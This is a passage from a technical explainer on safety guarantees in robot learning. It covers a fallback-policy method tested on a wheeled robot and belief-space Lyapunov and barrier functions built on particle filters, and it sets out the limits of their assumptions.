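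A robot with a 2% chance of getting stuck for good does not satisfy the assumption for any η below 1, since it never succeeds once it is stuck. The learning agent may then succeed much less than 98% of the time, because the critic can steer the robot to places where the known policy gets stuck more often.

In experiments by Yaremenko and colleagues, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target beyond a patch where it could move only very slowly. Across 20 random seeds, the agent reached the target in every episode. A version without the fallback succeeded in about half, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in at most 30%. The team then repeated the best episodes on a real TurtleBot3.

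The theorem covers only what happens eventually, so it does not explain the perfect score. With ν = 10⁻⁶ and the published bounds on the critic, Q0 was at least 0.2, so the agent could accept 200,000 updates or more before the known policy had to take over for good. An episode had at most 500 steps, so the robot's arrival within that time is an experimental result.

### When the controller cannot see the state

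A robot that can locate itself only by bumping into walls cannot use a policy that needs its exact position. It can use a policy based on its belief, the probability distribution of its state given all measurements so far. The next belief depends on the current belief, the action and a random measurement, so the belief is the state of a larger noisy system. Vahs and colleagues define control Lyapunov functions and barrier functions for this system.

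A particle filter represents the belief as N sample states, called particles. Between measurements, each particle moves according to the model with its own random noise. After a measurement, the filter draws N new particles from the old ones, and is more likely to draw those that make the measurement likely. The certificate is a function of all the particles together, so its input can contain more than 10,000 numbers.

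The robot first has to find out where it is. Vahs and colleagues sort the particles by their distance from the mean and, for 2,000 particles and a confidence of 95%, take the 1,901st smallest distance. If this is at most a chosen ε, the belief counts as localised. A belief CLF is positive for every belief that is not localised, and for each of these beliefs some action lowers the CLF's expected value by a fixed percentage. Among the actions that do so, the controller picks the one closest to what an ordinary controller would do at the mean position. The bumping robot may therefore detour to a wall, preferably one near its route.

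Nobody can guess such a function, so the team obtains it from reinforcement learning. Each step before localisation costs at least 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later costs. If W is the lowest possible expected discounted cost, it equals the present cost plus γ times the expected next value of W. Hence

E[W(next belief)] ≤ (W(belief) − 1)/γ,

which is below W(belief) as long as that is less than 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. Noise can still push W out of this range. From W = 20, Ville's inequality allows up to a 20% chance of reaching 100. The argument also requires the exact optimal cost, as Vahs and colleagues stress. A trained network only approximates it, and no grid check can cover a space with 10,000 dimensions.

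For safety, the controller ignores a small share of the particles, those that have come closest to danger, and applies a reciprocal barrier condition to each of the others. If this keeps the robot safe between two measurements with probability 1 − δ, then over M such intervals the probability is at least (1 − δ)^M. Staying safe with 95% probability over 100 measurements requires a δ of about 0.0005, and the statistical bound then needs at least 1,950 particles. (The paper's formula for δ contains a slip and would guarantee only 5% here.)

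In simulations and on a space-robotics platform, Vahs and colleagues report better safety and more completed tasks than with planners that handle everything in one search. The guarantees, however, depend on strong assumptions about the estimator:

- The particles are independent draws from the true belief. This holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and only if the models of the motion and the sensors are correct.
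- A measurement never turns a belief that counts as safe into one that does not. By Bayes' rule, the average risk after a measurement equals the risk before it, so a measurement that lowers the risk in some cases must raise it in others. If the risk is 4%, a perfect sensor reveals in 4% of cases that the robot is already in danger. Vahs and colleagues did not see a violation in their tests.
- The true state is as safe as the particles. But the controller chooses its actions to protect these particular particles, and the true state is not one of them. The share of safe particles can therefore be too optimistic, just as a network's error on its training data is.

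A single action must also satisfy the barrier condition for every protected particle. If the robot might be next to either of two facing walls, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so there may be no such action.
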